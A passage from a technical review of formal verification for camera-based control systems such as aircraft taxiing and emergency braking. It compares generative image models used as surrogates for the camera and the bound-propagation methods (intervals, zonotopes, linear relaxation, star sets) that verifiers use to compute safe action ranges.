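The encoder can map a new camera image to latent space, which shows whether the image falls in a region that the proof covers. This is a practical advantage over a cGAN, which requires a search for a latent vector that reproduces the image. But in this design the latents describe the whole image, including the vehicle's pose. There is no separate state input, so once the dynamics have produced a new set of states, nothing specifies which latent region to use for the next image. The method therefore verifies the controller's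 responses to sets of images but does not follow the loop over time.

Adding the state as an input to both the encoder and the decoder would close that gap, but a latent could still mean different things in different states. The VAE penalty depends on the square of each latent's mean, so reversing a latent's sign on one side of the runway leaves the loss unchanged. Akinwande and colleagues group VAEs with formal models of perception and write that such surrogates either miss some of the sensor's variation or are intractable in a closed loop. They do not test a VAE.

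### Conditions that stay constant over time

The meaning of a latent matters most when a proof follows the loop for many steps. On both benchmarks, the proofs let z take any value in its box at every step, which covers flickering lighting as well as steady lighting. Akinwande and colleagues recorded their colour braking images with one sun altitude per run, drawn between 0 and 90 degrees, but their proof lets the sun jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second.

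A small example shows how much this can cost. Let

x′ = −0.5x + z, with z between −1 and 1 and x = 0 at the start.

If z alternates between 1 and −1, x goes through 1, −1.5, 1.75 and −1.875, and its magnitude approaches 2. If z stays at 1, x goes through 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 and settles at 0.67. With a safety limit of 1.5, the system is safe under every constant z, but a proof that lets z change fails at the third step.

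How much looseness comes from letting z change at each step depends on the dynamics. In x′ = 0.5x + z, a constant z = 1 already drives x towards 2, and no changing sequence takes it further. The taxiing loop behaves more like this system. The calculation for taxiing uses the dynamics and steering rule given earlier, assumes small angles, and allows a steering error of up to 1 degree at each image. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, a constant error moves it about 1.35 m away, and the worst changing sequence moves it less than 1% farther. This calculation ignores errors that depend on the state, but it suggests that conditions changing between images are not the main source of looseness in taxiing.

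Runway position has the opposite problem, because it changes in a regular order that the surrogate system does not track. If the controller's position estimate is slightly too far left over a centerline dash and slightly too far right over a gap, the errors partly cancel on a real aircraft. But the proof must allow for the same error every second, which is close to the worst case in this loop.

#### When a fixed latent gives a false proof

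It is tempting to tighten the analysis by holding z fixed for the whole run. This is valid only if z means the same thing at every state. Let

x′ = 0.5x + w,

where w is the effect of the lighting on the controller, 1 in bright light and −1 in the dark, and let states above 1.5 be unsafe. In steady bright light, x goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the system is unsafe.

Suppose the generator has the switched latent from the runway example, so that w = z when x is at or below 0 and w = −z when x is above 0. With z fixed at 1, x goes through 1, −0.5, 0.75 and −0.625 and never exceeds 1. With z fixed at −1, x never rises above 0. Values of z between −1 and 1 give smaller movements of the same kind. The analysis would report the system as safe because no fixed z represents steady bright light.

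The failure appears when z can change between steps, because the sequence 1, −1, −1 keeps the light bright throughout. In general, if G represents a steady environment by a constant c, G′ represents it by the sequence z_k = T⁻¹(c), where T is evaluated at the system's state at step k. A proof that allows every latent value at every step covers this sequence for any T. This looser analysis is therefore safer for latents with no established meaning.

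For a latent with a known meaning, one compromise is to divide its range into narrow bands and run a separate proof for each, letting z change freely within the band. In the example x′ = −0.5x + z, restricting z to between 0.9 and 1 keeps x between 0 and 1 even if z flickers. For sun altitude, nine bands of 10 degrees would cover every run in which the sun stays within one band, but would require nine analyses.

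### How much of the latent range the proofs cover

A proof holds only for the box of latent values it covers, which can be much smaller than the range used in training. Katz and colleagues trained the taxiing generator with two latents between −1 and 1 but verified it with both between −0.8 and 0.8, because images near the edges had artefacts. The smaller box holds 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the training distribution.

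Removing artefacts is reasonable, since no camera would record them, but the cut also removes any good images that the generator produces only near the edges. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator can match each training image. Repeating that measurement with the latents confined to the smaller box would show whether the cut loses any real views.

The 64% applies to a single image. If each of the 16 images in a 16-second run had latents drawn afresh from the training distribution, all 16 sets would fall inside the box in only 0.08% of runs. The share also shrinks quickly as latents are added: the same cut applied to ten uniform latents, the number Ma and colleagues use, would keep 11%.

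If z is restricted to a smaller box, G and G′ could also give different safety results, even though they fit the training data equally well, because the same z can mean different things in each. Over the full latent range, they produce exactly the same set of images at each state, so letting z change freely gives the same true reachable set for both. Over the smaller box, the image sets can differ because T_s can move latents from inside the box to outside it.

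The braking proofs cover a far smaller range relative to the listed distribution. Cai and colleagues list four standard normal latents for both of their generators, but they verify with each latent within 0.01 of zero. A standard normal variable falls in that interval with a probability of about 0.8%, so all four do so with a probability of

0.00798⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 4 in a billion. If training drew latents as listed, it would produce one vector inside the box in roughly 250 million draws. To match the 64% covered in taxiing, the bounds would have to be about 1.62, or 160 times as wide.

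The width of the box is hard to interpret without knowing the training distribution. Dividing every latent by 100 and multiplying the corresponding first-layer weights by 100 gives the same images from a range 100 times narrower. Geng and colleagues trained the cGAN for their own braking system on latents between −0.05 and 0.05 and verified it over that whole range. So the 4-in-a-billion figure holds only if the released braking generators were trained on the standard normal latents that Cai and colleagues list.

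If they were, the grayscale braking proofs cover almost no variation in appearance, because the generator would produce nearly the same image every time at a given distance. Akinwande and colleagues kept the same bounds when they resolved all 10,000 cells of that benchmark, so their result would have the same limit. One could check this by comparing how much generated images vary across the latent box with how much CARLA images vary at the same distance.

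Geng and colleagues object to latents for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that a noise latent has no physical meaning, so its bounds have to be wide, and the image set then includes many views that the camera never takes. The braking bounds show that people can also choose narrow bounds. Cai and colleagues write that increasing the range or number of latents will require more scalable verification, so the available computation limits how much variation a proof can include.

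## Generators without noise latents

Nobody knows which values of a noise latent correspond to the lighting and markings a camera will capture, so any latent box is partly a guess. Two groups have stopped using noise latents for this reason, but they disagree about what to use instead.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latents in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, so their generator maps each state to exactly one image. They argue that GANs use latents to vary their images, whereas a verifier needs the particular image that corresponds to a state. Akinwande and colleagues reply that such a generator omits the environmental variation that makes verification hard. They keep latents but tie them to quantities that the simulator records.

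### One image per state

Geng and colleagues call their generator a deterministic world model. It is a small decoder in which three fully connected layers turn two state variables into a block of 3 × 12 × 12 numbers, and three transposed convolutions enlarge the block to a 96 × 96 grayscale image. The decoder has about 31,000 weights, compared with 232,000 for the distilled taxiing generator, whose images have only 128 pixels.

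In the 2025 version, they train the decoder by regression on 10,000 images for each task, recorded at states drawn uniformly from the state space. For a recorded image I and a generated image Î, the loss on the image is

L_rec = (1/HW) Σ w_ij (Î_ij − I_ij)²,

where H and W are the height and width in pixels and w_ij is the weight of pixel (i, j). The weights matter because the object that the controller needs may be tiny. A car of 10 × 10 pixels fills about 1% of the image, so with equal weights a decoder could leave it out and still get 99% of the pixels right.

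At first, Geng and colleagues gave dark pixels more weight, because the objects in their scenes were mostly darker than the background. *Action-Guided Reachability*, the 2026 revision of the same work, instead uses occlusion, which means covering part of an image, measuring how much the controller's action changes, and giving more weight to the parts that change it most. Occlusion also works for bright objects, but it can miss a feature if the controller can use another one in its place. For example, if a controller can steer by either edge of a road, covering one edge changes its action little, so neither edge gets much weight.

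A second loss compares the controller's action on the two images:

L_ctrl = ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖².

The total loss is L_rec + λL_ctrl, where λ sets the weight of the action term. In the 2025 version, λ is 0.001. On MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, adding the action term to the image loss cut the action error from 0.248 to 0.018, where actions range from −1 to 1.

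L_ctrl rewards generated images on which the controller takes the same action as on the real image, even when that action is wrong. It does not favour images that the controller reads correctly, so it has no built-in tendency to hide the controller's faults. In this respect it differs from training the generator on the controller's own state estimates, which is a mistake.

Geng and colleagues warn that at large values of λ, the decoder fits the given controller instead of the camera. The surrogate system would still follow the same path as the real one if C(Î) equalled C(I) at every state, whatever the images looked like, but training compares the actions only at the sampled states. Between those states, the decoder gets the action right only if it has learned how the scene changes, and an image that triggers the correct action at one state does not ensure the correct action at the next.

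A decoder fitted this way is also specific to one controller. Engineers usually retrain a controller that fails verification, and the decoder may then be wrong for the new version even though the camera and the scene have not changed. When λ is very large, there is hardly any reason to generate images, because one could instead fit a small network that maps the state directly to the action and verify that network.

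### How much of the gain comes from removing latents

In the 2026 version, Geng and colleagues compare their decoder with a cGAN on four tasks: MountainCar, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging a pendulum, and a braking system of their own. The decoder's mean squared image error is 3.2 to 16.6 times lower, and its action error is 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. With the same verifier and starting boxes, the decoder also gives robustness intervals that are 1.9 to 69 times narrower. A robustness interval is the computed range for the margin by which a run meets or misses its requirement.

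These are large gains, but the two generators differ in more than their latents. The decoder is trained by regression and the cGAN against a discriminator, and only the decoder gets feedback from the controller. An experiment in the 2025 version isolates the effect of this feedback. For each generator, Geng and colleagues measured how far the surrogate's path strays from the real one by adding up the differences in all state variables at each time step and taking the largest total over the run. The table gives a bound on this distance that should hold for 95% of starting states.

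| | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cGAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| Decoder, image loss only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Decoder, image and control losses | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

More than 98% of the improvement over the cGAN on CartPole and Pendulum, and 78% on MountainCar, comes before the control loss is added. So most of the gain in this test comes from regression, the absence of latents, or both. Running the cGAN with its latents fixed at a single value would have helped separate these two effects, because its image set would then have been as narrow as the decoder's and the two models would have differed only in image quality.

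The tasks also favour a generator without latents. CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum are simple simulated control problems from OpenAI Gym, drawn as a few flat shapes on a plain background. The state determines the image, so the cGAN's latents have nothing real to represent, and any variation they add is an error. In one example, the pendulum's angle is known to within 0.01 radians and each latent is kept between −0.1 and 0.1, but the cGAN's pixel bounds still smear the pendulum across the background. This is good evidence against noise latents when the state determines the image, but it is little evidence about a road whose appearance changes during the day.

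On such a road, a decoder without latents averages over the possible brightness levels, as plain regression does, so the proof covers only one medium brightness that the camera may never record. More training doesn't help, because the decoder has no input that specifies the scene's brightness. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

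Their own work suggests a way round this. In a harder version of their braking task, they treat the strength of the brakes and the car's deceleration without braking as two extra state variables. Neither appears in the image, but both affect the car's motion. Lighting could be added in the same way, as a state variable that affects the image and that the dynamics leave unchanged, so it wouldn't flicker during a run. The decoder would still produce exactly one image for each input, but the state space would have one more dimension to divide into cells.

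On this view, a physical latent is the same input as a constant state variable. Geng and colleagues object to latents without a physical meaning, so their objection has little force against a latent that represents the height of the sun. Such a latent still enlarges the image set, but it does so because the real camera's images vary with the sun's height.

### Latents that rescale and shift

The decoder of Akinwande and colleagues starts much like the deterministic one. A linear layer turns the state into a 4 × 4 grid with 32 channels. Three transposed convolutions then each double the grid's width and height, producing h₃, a 32 × 32 grid with eight channels. A last convolution turns h₃ into the red, green and blue channels of the image.

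The latents z enter only near the end, through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM):

FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z)) ⊙ h + β(z).

Here γ(z) and β(z) are linear functions of the latents plus a constant, with one value of each per channel, and ⊙ multiplies every position in a channel by that channel's factor. If γ is −0.5 for a channel that contains the sunlit road, the sunlit road becomes half as strong everywhere in the picture. Akinwande and colleagues apply FiLM twice, to the eight channels and to the image:

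g(s, z) = tanh(FiLM(Conv(FiLM(h₃; z)); z)).

All the weights that produce γ and β start at zero. FiLM therefore leaves its input unchanged at first, so the network begins as a decoder of state alone and learns the effect of the latents during training. With one latent, only 44 of the 28,591 weights produce γ and β. The eight channels and three colours each have a scale and a shift, and each scale or shift takes two weights.

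In this design, the state determines eight layers, and the sun latent can change only each layer's strength and brightness. It can fade a shadow in or out, but it can move the shadow around the car only by fading between layers that show it in different places. Akinwande and colleagues chose this design so that the state would determine where things appear in the image and the latents would determine only how they look.

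It encourages that separation but does not guarantee it. Suppose one channel contains the outline of the car ahead as it looks from 20 m, and another contains a slightly smaller outline. If a higher sun strengthens the second channel and weakens the first, the car will appear farther away. Varying the sun's height while keeping the car's distance fixed would show whether this happens.

The recorded labels fix the meaning of the latent, but only where there are training images. A cGAN's noise latent is impossible to interpret because the same value can stand for bright light on one side of the runway and dim light on the other without changing the loss. Here, every training image is labelled with its true sun altitude, so a decoder that switched the meaning from one state to another would draw the wrong light for half of its images, and the regression loss would penalise each of them.

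The loss adds a structural similarity (SSIM) term to the absolute pixel differences. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. Training uses no discriminator or feedback from the controller and takes about 30 seconds on one H100.

### The training data and the fidelity results

For colour braking, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 runs (13,056 frames) in Town01, one of CARLA's maps. The runs start between 5 and 60 m from the obstacle at speeds of 2 to 30 m/s, and the braking controller uses the true state. Each run has a single sun altitude between 0 and 90 degrees. They used 150 runs for training, 40 for validation and 50 for the final test, so no test image comes from a training or validation run.

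This decoder seems to take speed as an input, unlike the original braking generator. Its count of 28,591 weights is exactly what we would expect if it takes both distance and speed and its transposed convolutions use the common 4 × 4 kernel. Speed might help the decoder reproduce real effects, such as the camera tilting when the car brakes. But it also lets the decoder associate speed with image features that varied with it only by coincidence over 150 runs.

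In the test, each generator produced an image from the state of a held-out frame. RMSE is the root-mean-square pixel error between that image and the real one, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Generator | Weights | RMSE | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxiing | DCGAN, Katz and colleagues | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | distilled network, Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
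| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | cGAN, Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | attention GAN, Cai and colleagues | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

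The colour result is the most striking. The new decoder reaches an SSIM of 0.823, against 0.489 for the GAN, with a network less than a hundredth of the size. This is also the least even comparison, because the decoder received the true sun altitude of each test frame while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range, so only the decoder had information about the scene's brightness. The grayscale decoder did not receive the sun altitude, and its pixel error is only 10% below the GAN's, compared with 38% in colour. Its SSIM advantage is still large, so the sun altitude can't explain the whole difference.

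Another possible reason is that the GANs were trained on a different scene. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, and the test frames come from the same series of runs as the new decoder's training data. If the older images show a different road or parked car, the GANs would score badly here even if they reproduced their own scene well.

The taxiing comparison avoids this problem because all the generators learned from the images that Katz and colleagues released. The new decoder is almost the same size as the distilled network, and its pixel error is 21% lower. I trust this figure more than the braking ones, but pixel error favours regression. Suppose a dash of brightness 1 appears in half the frames taken near some state and a gap of brightness 0 in the other half. A generator that always draws a proper dash has an RMSE of 0.71 on that patch, while one that always draws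 a half-bright smear, which no camera would record, has an RMSE of 0.5.

A proof depends more on whether the image set contains the real frame than on whether one chosen image lies close to it. Searching each generator's latent box for the image nearest to each test frame would measure this directly. Katz and colleagues ran this kind of search to detect mode collapse, but Akinwande and colleagues don't report one.

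#### What the sun altitude leaves out

The formal description of the braking benchmark includes weather among the conditions that affect the camera, but the trained decoder's only latent is the height of the sun. It has no latent for rain, fog, cloud or the sun's compass direction, which determines where shadows fall. The sun's height stops at the horizon, so the decoder generates no night scenes. All the frames come from one town, and no input changes the model or colour of the car ahead, adds other traffic, or puts dirt on the lens. A proof with this generator therefore covers only a car braking in one place at different times of day.

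A simulator can vary most of these things, so more latents are possible, but adding them requires more data. With one latent, 150 training runs sample the sun's altitude every 0.6 degrees on average. The same runs spread evenly over two latents would give about 12 values of each, and over three, about five. FiLM may also be too simple for some latents. For example, rain on the lens distorts particular parts of the picture, which rescaling whole channels can't reproduce.

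### Images from geometry

A learned decoder, with or without latents, can produce wrong images for states between those in its training data. Some researchers avoid this by computing the image from the scene's geometry.

Santa Cruz and colleagues do so for flat targets such as road signs and runway markings. Their geometric generative model has the form of a neural network, but nobody trains it, because all its weights follow from the camera's specifications and the shape of the target. The input is the camera's pose ξ, made up of three coordinates and three angles. The model first finds where each corner v of the target lands in the image:

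λ = K(R(ξ)v + T(ξ)).

R rotates the corner and T shifts it into the camera's frame of reference. K contains the focal length and the image centre. Dividing the first two entries of λ by the third gives the corner's position in pixels.

The model then decides which pixels lie inside the target. For a pixel and each edge of a convex polygon, it computes a number aᵢ whose sign shows on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which is the case exactly when

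Σ|aᵢ| = |Σaᵢ|.

Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, so ordinary network layers can perform this test. Joining polygons or cutting one out of another produces more complicated shapes. The construction is exact up to pixel rounding, but the network is large. For runway markings made of 19 polygons at 640 × 480 pixels, the largest layer has 47 million units.

Santa Cruz and colleagues use these images to train a second network that estimates the pose, and they bound its error. Their theorem says that the error is at most

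(δ + η)(L_G L_N + 1) + ε.

Here δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image, η is the spacing of a grid of test poses, and ε is the worst error on that grid. L_G limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_N limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. For a slow-vehicle sign 0.35 to 1.5 m from the camera, the bound is 434 mm in position and 21.8 degrees in rotation. For a small model of the runway markings, 1.2 to 4 m away, it is 2.03 m and 31.5 degrees. Nearly all of the position bound comes from ε, so a more accurate estimator would make that bound much tighter.

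The argument has a gap because it assumes that the image changes gradually with the pose. These images are black and white, so even a tiny movement can flip a pixel completely when an edge crosses it. No finite L_G allows for that, yet the calculation uses L_G = 1. Bounding how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses would probably repair the proof, but the numbers would be somewhat larger.

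The theorem bounds the error of one estimate from one image and does not cover the closed loop. To extend it, a verifier for state-based controllers could treat the estimate as the true pose plus any error up to the bound. Few controllers would pass if the estimate could be off by 2 m at a distance of 4 m or less.

Lighting is not an input to this model. In experiments with a real camera, Santa Cruz and colleagues converted the frames to black and white before estimating the pose, which discards most brightness information. An extra term in the bound covers a limited number of wrong pixels. For the sign, errors in 1% of the pixels would add about 9 mm. A large object in front of the target or a change of light across the whole image can exceed that limit. To handle clutter, they divide the poses into regions and, for each region, blank out every pixel that the target can't reach. The method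 suits standard markings in full view, where the target is the only object the controller needs in the image.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, do follow the closed loop. They cut a picture of the scene into separate objects and work out how the state moves each one. Their example is Acrobot, a Gym task with two linked arms. The angle of the first arm rotates that arm's part of the picture. The second arm's part rotates by its own angle and shifts to wherever the first arm ends. With Y₀ for the background, Y₁ and Y₂ for the moved pictures of the arms, and masks α₁ and α₂ that are 1 where an arm is and 0 elsewhere, the full image is

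Y = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)Y₀ + α₁(1 − α₂)Y₁ + α₂Y₂.

The second arm hides the first where they overlap, and the background fills the rest.

Estornell and colleagues bound each pixel from above and below by linear functions of the angle over a range such as 40 to 45 degrees. Because all the pixels of an arm depend on the same angle, these bounds keep some of the relationship between pixels that constant bounds on each pixel would lose. The method then bounds the blended image, the controller's action and the next state, and repeats this for later steps. On colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the image set takes 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot.

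They point out that a learned generator may not overapproximate the states the system can reach, because its images may be wrong. Their own bounds cover every image that the moving cut-outs can form, which is an advantage when the scene consists of cut-outs, as the Gym tasks nearly do. Their general definition of transformations also allows a pixel's brightness p to become ψp + φ, the same scaling and shifting that FiLM applies to channels. With ranges for ψ and φ, a proof could cover brighter and darker images without training. Their experiments use only movements, however, so their results include no more lighting variation than those of Geng and colleagues.

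Neither benchmark scene can be split this neatly into separate objects. In emergency braking, the parked car could be treated as one object that doubles in size as the distance halves, but the road and buildings around it change in more complicated ways. Taxiing is harder still because when the aircraft moves sideways, paint close to the camera shifts much further across the image than paint far down the runway. No rotation, shift or uniform scaling of a flat picture can reproduce that difference.

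## From a cell of states to a set of images and actions

For a cell c of the state grid and a latent box Z, the image set contains every image that the generator G can produce from them:

G(c × Z) = { G(s, z) : s in c, z in Z }.

This set has infinitely many members, so a verifier can't list them. Instead, it passes a compact description of the set through each layer of the generator and then through the controller, enlarging the described set wherever it can't compute a layer's effect exactly. The result is a range guaranteed to contain every action the controller could take.

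In taxiing, four inputs determine all 128 pixels, so the image set is a curved surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. The tightness of the final range depends largely on how well the description of this set captures how the pixels vary together.

### Two pixels

Take an image of just two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-gray so that it can be negative. The position p brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, as a painted line would if it moved from one to the other. The latent z brightens both. The controller subtracts the second pixel from the first:

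G(p, z) = (z + p, z − p)

u = x₁ − x₂.

Let p lie between 0 and 0.1 and the latent z between −0.5 and 0.5. The latent cancels in the action u = (z + p) − (z − p) = 2p, so the true range of actions is [0, 0.2].

The simplest description of the image set is an interval for each pixel. Here x₁ lies in [−0.5, 0.6] and x₂ in [−0.6, 0.5], so the interval calculation gives u a range of [−1.0, 1.2], 11 times as wide as the true range. The calculation includes images with a bright first pixel and a dark second pixel, although the generator always brightens both together. The true image set is a thin diagonal strip that fills about a sixth of the box formed by the two intervals.

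Using smaller cells, the usual remedy for a loose bound, barely helps here. Halving the range of p gives bounds of [−1.0, 1.1] and [−0.9, 1.2]. Even if p is known exactly, the bound is still 2 wide, because the looseness comes from z. Splitting z into pieces of width w tightens the bound for the whole cell to [−w, 0.2 + w], so 100 pieces bring each end within 0.01 of its true value. With four latents, 100 pieces per latent would mean 100 million boxes.

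The verifier can avoid this problem by keeping p and z as symbols. If it stores x₁ as z + p and x₂ as z − p, then without any splitting the subtraction gives 2p, whose exact range is [0, 0.2].

Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern at full scale when they tested boxes of starting states with sides 1%, 3% or 10% of the full range. On braking, their decoder without latents gave much narrower results on the small boxes than on the large ones, while the cGAN gave wide results on all of them. Part of that width may be real, because their verifier keeps the latents as symbols and a noise latent can change what the controller does.

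### Zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets

Three kinds of description keep some of the connection between pixels.

A zonotope writes every pixel as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which varies between −1 and 1. In the example, p = 0.05 + 0.05e₁ and z = 0.5e₂, so

x₁ = 0.05 + 0.05e₁ + 0.5e₂

x₂ = −0.05 − 0.05e₁ + 0.5e₂.

Subtracting removes e₂ and leaves 0.1 + 0.1e₁, which is again [0, 0.2].

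For each pixel, linear relaxation stores a lower and an upper bound on its value, both linear functions of the inputs. The verifiers LiRPA and CROWN work this way. A star set represents the image as a linear function of some variables, as a zonotope does, but adds linear constraints on those variables, such as "z is at least −p". These constraints let it represent sets with slanted cuts that a zonotope can't.

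All three are exact as long as the layers are linear. They differ once the network contains a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the controller applies a ReLU to each pixel before subtracting:

u = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

The true range is still [0, 0.2]. The descriptions give these results:

| Description | Range of u |
| --- | --- |
| Intervals | −0.50 to 0.60 |
| Zonotope | −0.32 to 0.42 |
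| Linear bounds with the best slopes | −0.27 to 0.38 |
| Exact star sets | 0 to 0.20 |

The zonotope loses precision because it can't represent the bend in a ReLU's graph and must cover the graph with a straight band. For the first pixel, whose input runs from −0.5 to 0.6, the band has slope 0.6/1.1 = 0.545 and height 0.273. For the second, the slope is 0.455 and the height is the same. Because the slopes differ, z no longer cancels completely, and the two bands together add an uncertainty of ±0.273.

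In linear relaxation, the lower line can be chosen separately from the upper one, since any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Bounding u from above requires an upper line for the first pixel and a lower line for the second. If the lower line also has a slope of 0.545, z cancels and the bound falls to 0.545 × (2p + 0.5), or at most 0.38. Akinwande and colleagues call this tuning of slopes "abstraction optimization" and run 20 rounds of it in their braking analysis.

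An exact star-set method uses a separate small star set for each of the three possible combinations of signs. Both pixels can be positive, both can be negative, or the first can be positive and the second negative. In the mixed case, z lies between −p and p, a slanted constraint that a star set can store.

With exact star sets, the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose input might have either sign. The joined taxiing network has about 1,056 hidden units, so the method is practical only if most of their inputs keep one sign throughout the cell. Cai and colleagues used exact star sets on taxiing but found them infeasible for braking, where the networks are larger and include activations other than ReLU. Approximate star sets avoid the case split by enclosing each ReLU in a triangle. In the two-pixel example, they give the same range as the best linear bounds.

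Splitting the inputs works much better when the description records how the pixels vary together. If z is cut at −0.1 and 0.1, neither ReLU's input changes sign in the outer pieces, so the zonotope is exact there. In the middle piece, the zonotope gives [−0.1, 0.2], which is also the overall range. Intervals with the same three pieces give [−0.4, 0.6].

### The steering range in one taxiing cell

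Katz and colleagues combined zonotopes with splitting to compute the steering range for each of the 16,384 taxiing cells, which measure about 0.17 m by 0.47 degrees. The joined network estimates the position p̂ and heading θ̂, so the smallest steering angle in a cell c is

minimum of −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, over all s in c and all z with both latents between −0.8 and 0.8.

Minimizing the negative of the same expression gives the largest angle. The grid therefore requires 32,768 of these optimizations.

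Each one is a branch-and-bound search. DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier that Katz and colleagues modified for the purpose, computes a lower bound on the steering angle over the four-dimensional box of states and latents. Running the network on any single input in the box gives an upper bound on the minimum angle. The search splits the box, bounds each piece, and can drop any piece whose lower bound is above the smallest angle found so far. It stops when the gap between the two bounds is at most 0.0001.

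The grid divides only the states, but this search can split the latents. This matters because, as in the two-pixel example, dividing position and heading more finely can't remove looseness that comes from a latent.

The tolerance is tiny compared with the range itself. Even if the perception network read every image perfectly, the steering angle would vary across a cell by

0.74 × 0.172 + 0.44 × 0.469 ≈ 0.33 degrees,

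because the cell contains different positions and headings. Any width beyond that comes from the latents or from errors in the perception network. In the version of the benchmark that holds each steering angle for a second, a range of 0.33 degrees in steering becomes about 0.33 degrees in heading, or 70% of a cell's height. An error of 0.0001 is negligible next to this. For taxiing, then, the bound on the action is almost exact for the given generator, and a failed proof must have another cause.

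One cause is that a minimum and a maximum steering angle don't preserve the link between each state in the cell and its angle. The dynamics step must then combine the leftmost position with every angle in the range, including angles that the controller would choose only on the right. Star sets preserve this link, so Cai and colleagues pass them to the dynamics step instead of the two bounds.

The taxiing network is no longer hard for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. One of its benchmarks, LinearizeNN, uses Katz and colleagues' joined network with the same latent box. Each of its 60 problems is to determine whether the network's output stays within a given margin of a linear formula over some region of states and latents. Nine tools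 solved all 60, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

### What tighter bounds cost

Geng and colleagues compared four verifiers on their decoder without latents. In each of their four tasks, they followed ten boxes of starting states for 20 steps. The table gives the average width of the robustness interval, which bounds a run's margin. These widths include the effect of the dynamics over all 20 steps, so they are not action ranges for a single cell.

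| Verifier | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking | Seconds per braking box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 0.695 | 0.315 | 1.533 | 1.960 | 0.13 |
| LiRPA, forward and backward | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.847 | 0.624 | 1.85 |
| CROWN, backward | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.545 | 0.231 | 97.7 |
| Approximate star sets | 0.010 | 0.161 | 0.571 | 0.205 | 149 |

For braking, the margin is in metres because the car must stop between 0 and 3.5 m from the vehicle ahead. Star sets reduce the uncertainty in that margin to about 0.2 m, compared with almost 2 m for intervals, but they take more than 1,000 times as long. Box widths vary greatly around the averages, with some boxes ten times as wide as others. For LiRPA on braking, the standard deviation is 0.52, nearly as large as the average.

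LiRPA and CROWN both use linear bounds, but their running times differ because they bound the units inside the network differently. Backward CROWN finds a unit's bounds by working back from it to the inputs, and it must repeat this for each nonlinear unit. The image layer alone has 9,216 of these. LiRPA's mixed mode first carries linear functions of the inputs forward through the network, which takes little computation here because the decoder has only two inputs. It then needs far fewer backward passes, but its bounds for the inner units are looser.

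Geng and colleagues chose LiRPA because analyzing a whole region takes thousands of calls. In the braking problem, one CROWN call takes as long as about 53 LiRPA calls, which is enough time to split a two-dimensional box into seven slices along each dimension and run LiRPA on every piece. Linear bounds are tight on small boxes, so splitting is often the better use of the time. The advantage shrinks as the number of state dimensions grows. In four dimensions, 53 boxes allow fewer than three slices along each dimension.

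The interval method is faster than LiRPA, but its bounds are too loose for the speed to make up for it. In 400 seconds of computing time on MountainCar, the interval method analyzed 29,125 boxes and left 27% of the starting region undecided, while LiRPA analyzed 3,837 and left 0.9% undecided. On Pendulum, the interval method decided nothing in 68,437 attempts, while LiRPA left 23% undecided.

#### How much of the looseness comes from the images

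A reachable set can be too large because the verifier overestimates the range of actions or because it handles the dynamics loosely. Geng and colleagues separated the two by computing three sets for each box:

- The true set, estimated from 4,096 simulated runs of the surrogate system.
- A dynamics-only set, in which the range of actions comes from a dense grid of sampled states, so that only the dynamics add looseness.
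- The full LiRPA set, with bounds on everything.

With W for the average width of each set, the share of the looseness caused by the generator and controller together is

η = (W_LiRPA − W_dynamics) / (W_LiRPA − W_true).

The table gives the average for each task and box size.

| Width of the starting box | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the full range | 36% | 38% | 46% | 62% |
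| 3% | 68% | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 96% | 89% | 83% | 84% |

The images hardly change across a small box, so linear bounds fit the network closely and much of the remaining looseness comes from the dynamics. On a large box, many ReLU inputs can take either sign, which makes the linear bounds loose. A better verifier therefore helps less on the smallest boxes than on the largest.

The percentages are rough because each row is based on three or four boxes per task, and the braking figure for the smallest boxes has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Sampling can miss extreme actions, which makes the dynamics-only set too narrow and the share attributed to the images too high. That share also depends on the verifier, and would have been smaller with CROWN, which gives tighter bounds on the same networks. The decoder has no latents, so the figures don't measure how much looseness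 a wide latent box would add.

### Layers that are hard to bound

Linear bounds pass through fully connected, convolutional and transposed convolutional layers without loss, because these layers only multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add the results. The bounds lose some precision at ReLU and tanh, but each is a function of one variable whose curve can be enclosed between two lines. The difficult layers are those that multiply or divide two quantities that both depend on the input.

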